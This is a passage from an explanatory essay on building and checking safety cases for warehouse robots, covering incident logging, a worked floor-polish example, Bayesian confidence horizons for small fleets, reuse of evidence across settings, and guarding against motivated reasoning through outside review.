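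Each log entry also needs the software version, the sensor readings and the conditions at the time. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a stop was necessary, or which software version was running.

Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the limit, and that a correct warning may come too late for anyone to respond. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a robot injures someone and no lower-level indicator gave a warning, the owner was measuring the wrong things.

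### A slippery floor

The log could reveal a false assumption by showing more late stops than the safety case allows. The hundred robots make about 2,500 stops a day, nearly all with nobody in danger. The safety case allows 2 late stops in 50,000, or about one every ten days. If the fleet met this claim, five or more late stops in one week would happen by chance about once in 24 years.

One Monday the cleaners start using a new floor polish. By Wednesday evening the robots have made 7,500 stops, and five were late. The slowest took 1.2 seconds to brake instead of 0.9. The fifth late stop halts the fleet. Nobody has been hit, because nobody was in the way during the late stops.

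Over the whole warehouse, one stop in 1,500 was late. If the same share applies to real demands, and every late stop injures someone, the harm rate is about seven times the target. But all five late stops happened in the packing area, where the robots had made only 1,250 stops, so one stop in 250 was late there. If half of all demands also arise in the packing area, the harm rate is about 20 times the target, and the fleet would seriously injure someone in less than seven months, on average. Five events give only a rough estimate, but the estimated rate is easily high enough to justify the halt.

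This is the reason Herd and colleagues keep separate evidence for each situation. Their method also tracks how much is still unknown, with the formula

uncertainty = W / (n + W)

where n is the number of observations in that situation and W is usually the number of possible outcomes, here two. After 1,998 stops on the old polish, the uncertainty is 0.1 per cent. After 18 stops on the new one, it is 10 per cent. The figure shows only how little data there is, so it cannot replace the count of late stops.

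The owner could limit the robots to half speed in the packing area. At that speed, even the slowest of the five would have stopped in about 0.6 seconds. Going back to the old polish is simpler. Either way, the safety case needs a new assumption about what the cleaners put on the floor, and the brake tests need to include it. The outcome involved some luck, because the chance of a serious injury during those three days was about 1.5 per cent.

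### Starting with a few robots

An owner can expose fewer people to such mistakes by starting with a small fleet and adding robots as the record grows. Bishop and colleagues (2022) calculate how much further operation a clean record supports. They start with the assessor's confidence that the robot has no dangerous design fault and use conservative Bayesian inference to assume the worst about everything else.

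The worst case is a fault rare enough to stay hidden during the pilot but common enough to cause harm soon afterwards. Suppose the assessor is 92 per cent confident that there is no such fault, and wants 95 per cent confidence that no accident will happen in the next period, which is five times as long as the pilot. The worst fault has about a 70 per cent chance of staying hidden during the pilot, and a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of then staying hidden throughout the next period. After a clean pilot, the chance of an accident is

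(0.08 × 0.7 × 0.83) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.7) ≈ 0.048

This is just under 5 per cent, so the clean record supports five times as much future operation. Bishop and colleagues call this limit the confidence horizon. With 82 per cent initial confidence, the horizon would be only as long as the pilot.

A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If five robots run for two years without an accident, they have completed 120 robot-months, which supports another 600. Five robots would take ten years to complete those. If the owner adds ten robots a month, the horizon is only about ten months away, although it moves further off as the robots complete more months without an accident. In Bishop and colleagues' example, adding three robots a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon at least 15.4 months away.

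These results hold only if the robots and their use stay the same and the pilot fairly represents later conditions. They do not cover physical breakdowns, such as worn brakes, which the owner must assess separately. A single accident also destroys the confidence completely. Bishop and colleagues think the method suits small fleets in controlled places such as factories and mines, but that for driverless cars on public roads it suits only the early period.

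A pilot also cannot show that the robots meet the target. Five robots running for two years complete 87,600 hours. With no serious injuries in that time, the zero-failure bound is one injury in about 29,000 hours, some 340 times the target rate. The pilot can, however, measure the demand rate well. At the rate in the camera footage, the five robots would have about 73 demands, enough to estimate the rate to within 23 per cent.

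The ethical objection is that the company is experimenting on people who have not agreed to take part. At the seminar that Troubitsyna and colleagues report, participants disagreed about whether a company should remove the safety driver while it is still gathering evidence. Some argued that the company had to show the car could manage without one before selling it. Others thought this was really about marketing, and that a safety driver should stay while the company is building confidence.

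If the owner keeps a supervisor, the record describes the robot and supervisor together, so the owner would have to count every intervention that might have prevented an injury as a dangerous failure of the robot. That seems worth accepting to avoid exposing pickers to an untested machine. Starting with a few robots limits the total harm, but it doesn't protect the pickers who work beside the first five, who face the greatest uncertainty. The owner should at least tell them about that uncertainty, and start the robots at a speed at which a failure would be unlikely to injure them seriously.

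### Carrying evidence to a new setting

Suppose the owner opens a second warehouse with wider aisles. Discarding the first warehouse's record would waste evidence, but counting all of it would assume that the two warehouses are equivalent. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of the earlier evidence still counts when a driverless car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In the paper's example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer scenarios.

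The result depends on several conditions:

- The car itself has not changed.
- It has had no failures in either season.
- The assessor is already 80 per cent confident, for each season, that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.
- The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter.

The last figure is a judgement prompted by the share of difficult scenarios, which is 9 per cent in summer driving and 14 per cent in winter driving. The data do not determine how confident an assessor should be.

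The benefit of winter evidence also levels off. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the assessor is 84.4 per cent confident that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this confidence to 89.9 per cent, but further winter driving adds progressively less because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. A limit of one failure in 1,000 scenarios is also ten times weaker than the one failure in 10,000 demands that the warehouse case needs.

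The discount of roughly eight to one is therefore an illustration, and an owner could not apply it directly to another robot. Moving a robot to wider aisles might meet the conditions, but moving it to a shop with children would not, because nobody could reasonably be 90 per cent confident that the shop was no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have not yet extended this framework to software updates, probably the change owners face most often.

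### Whether a safety case only justifies a decision already made

The people who write a safety case usually want the robot to go into service, so they may look for evidence that supports this and explain away the rest. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that writing a safety case is motivated reasoning, and lists overconfidence and deference to authority among the biases that can affect it. Critics cited in *Safety cases for frontier AI* say that a safety case can give false assurance because writing a good one and reviewing it properly are both very hard.

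The usual response is to search for defeaters while building the case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends documenting every doubt and its resolution, because outside reviewers typically arrive only when the case is nearly finished. The people writing the case can also write a counter-case, which argues that the robot is unsafe. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes basing the argument on earlier analyses meant to find hazards, since the engineers who did them had a reason to look for problems.

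Outside review can find gaps in a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers went through an AI developer's argument step by step and found poorly defined terms, missing reasons and unresolved defeaters.

None of this removes the owner's motive, and a team that wants to launch can record a doubt and then dismiss it too easily. The remedy is stronger if the owner commits to limits before seeing the data and gives someone outside the project the power to enforce them. If the owner raises the limit from five late stops a week to ten after the trouble with the floor polish, the change is on record, and a regulator can ask what new evidence justified it.
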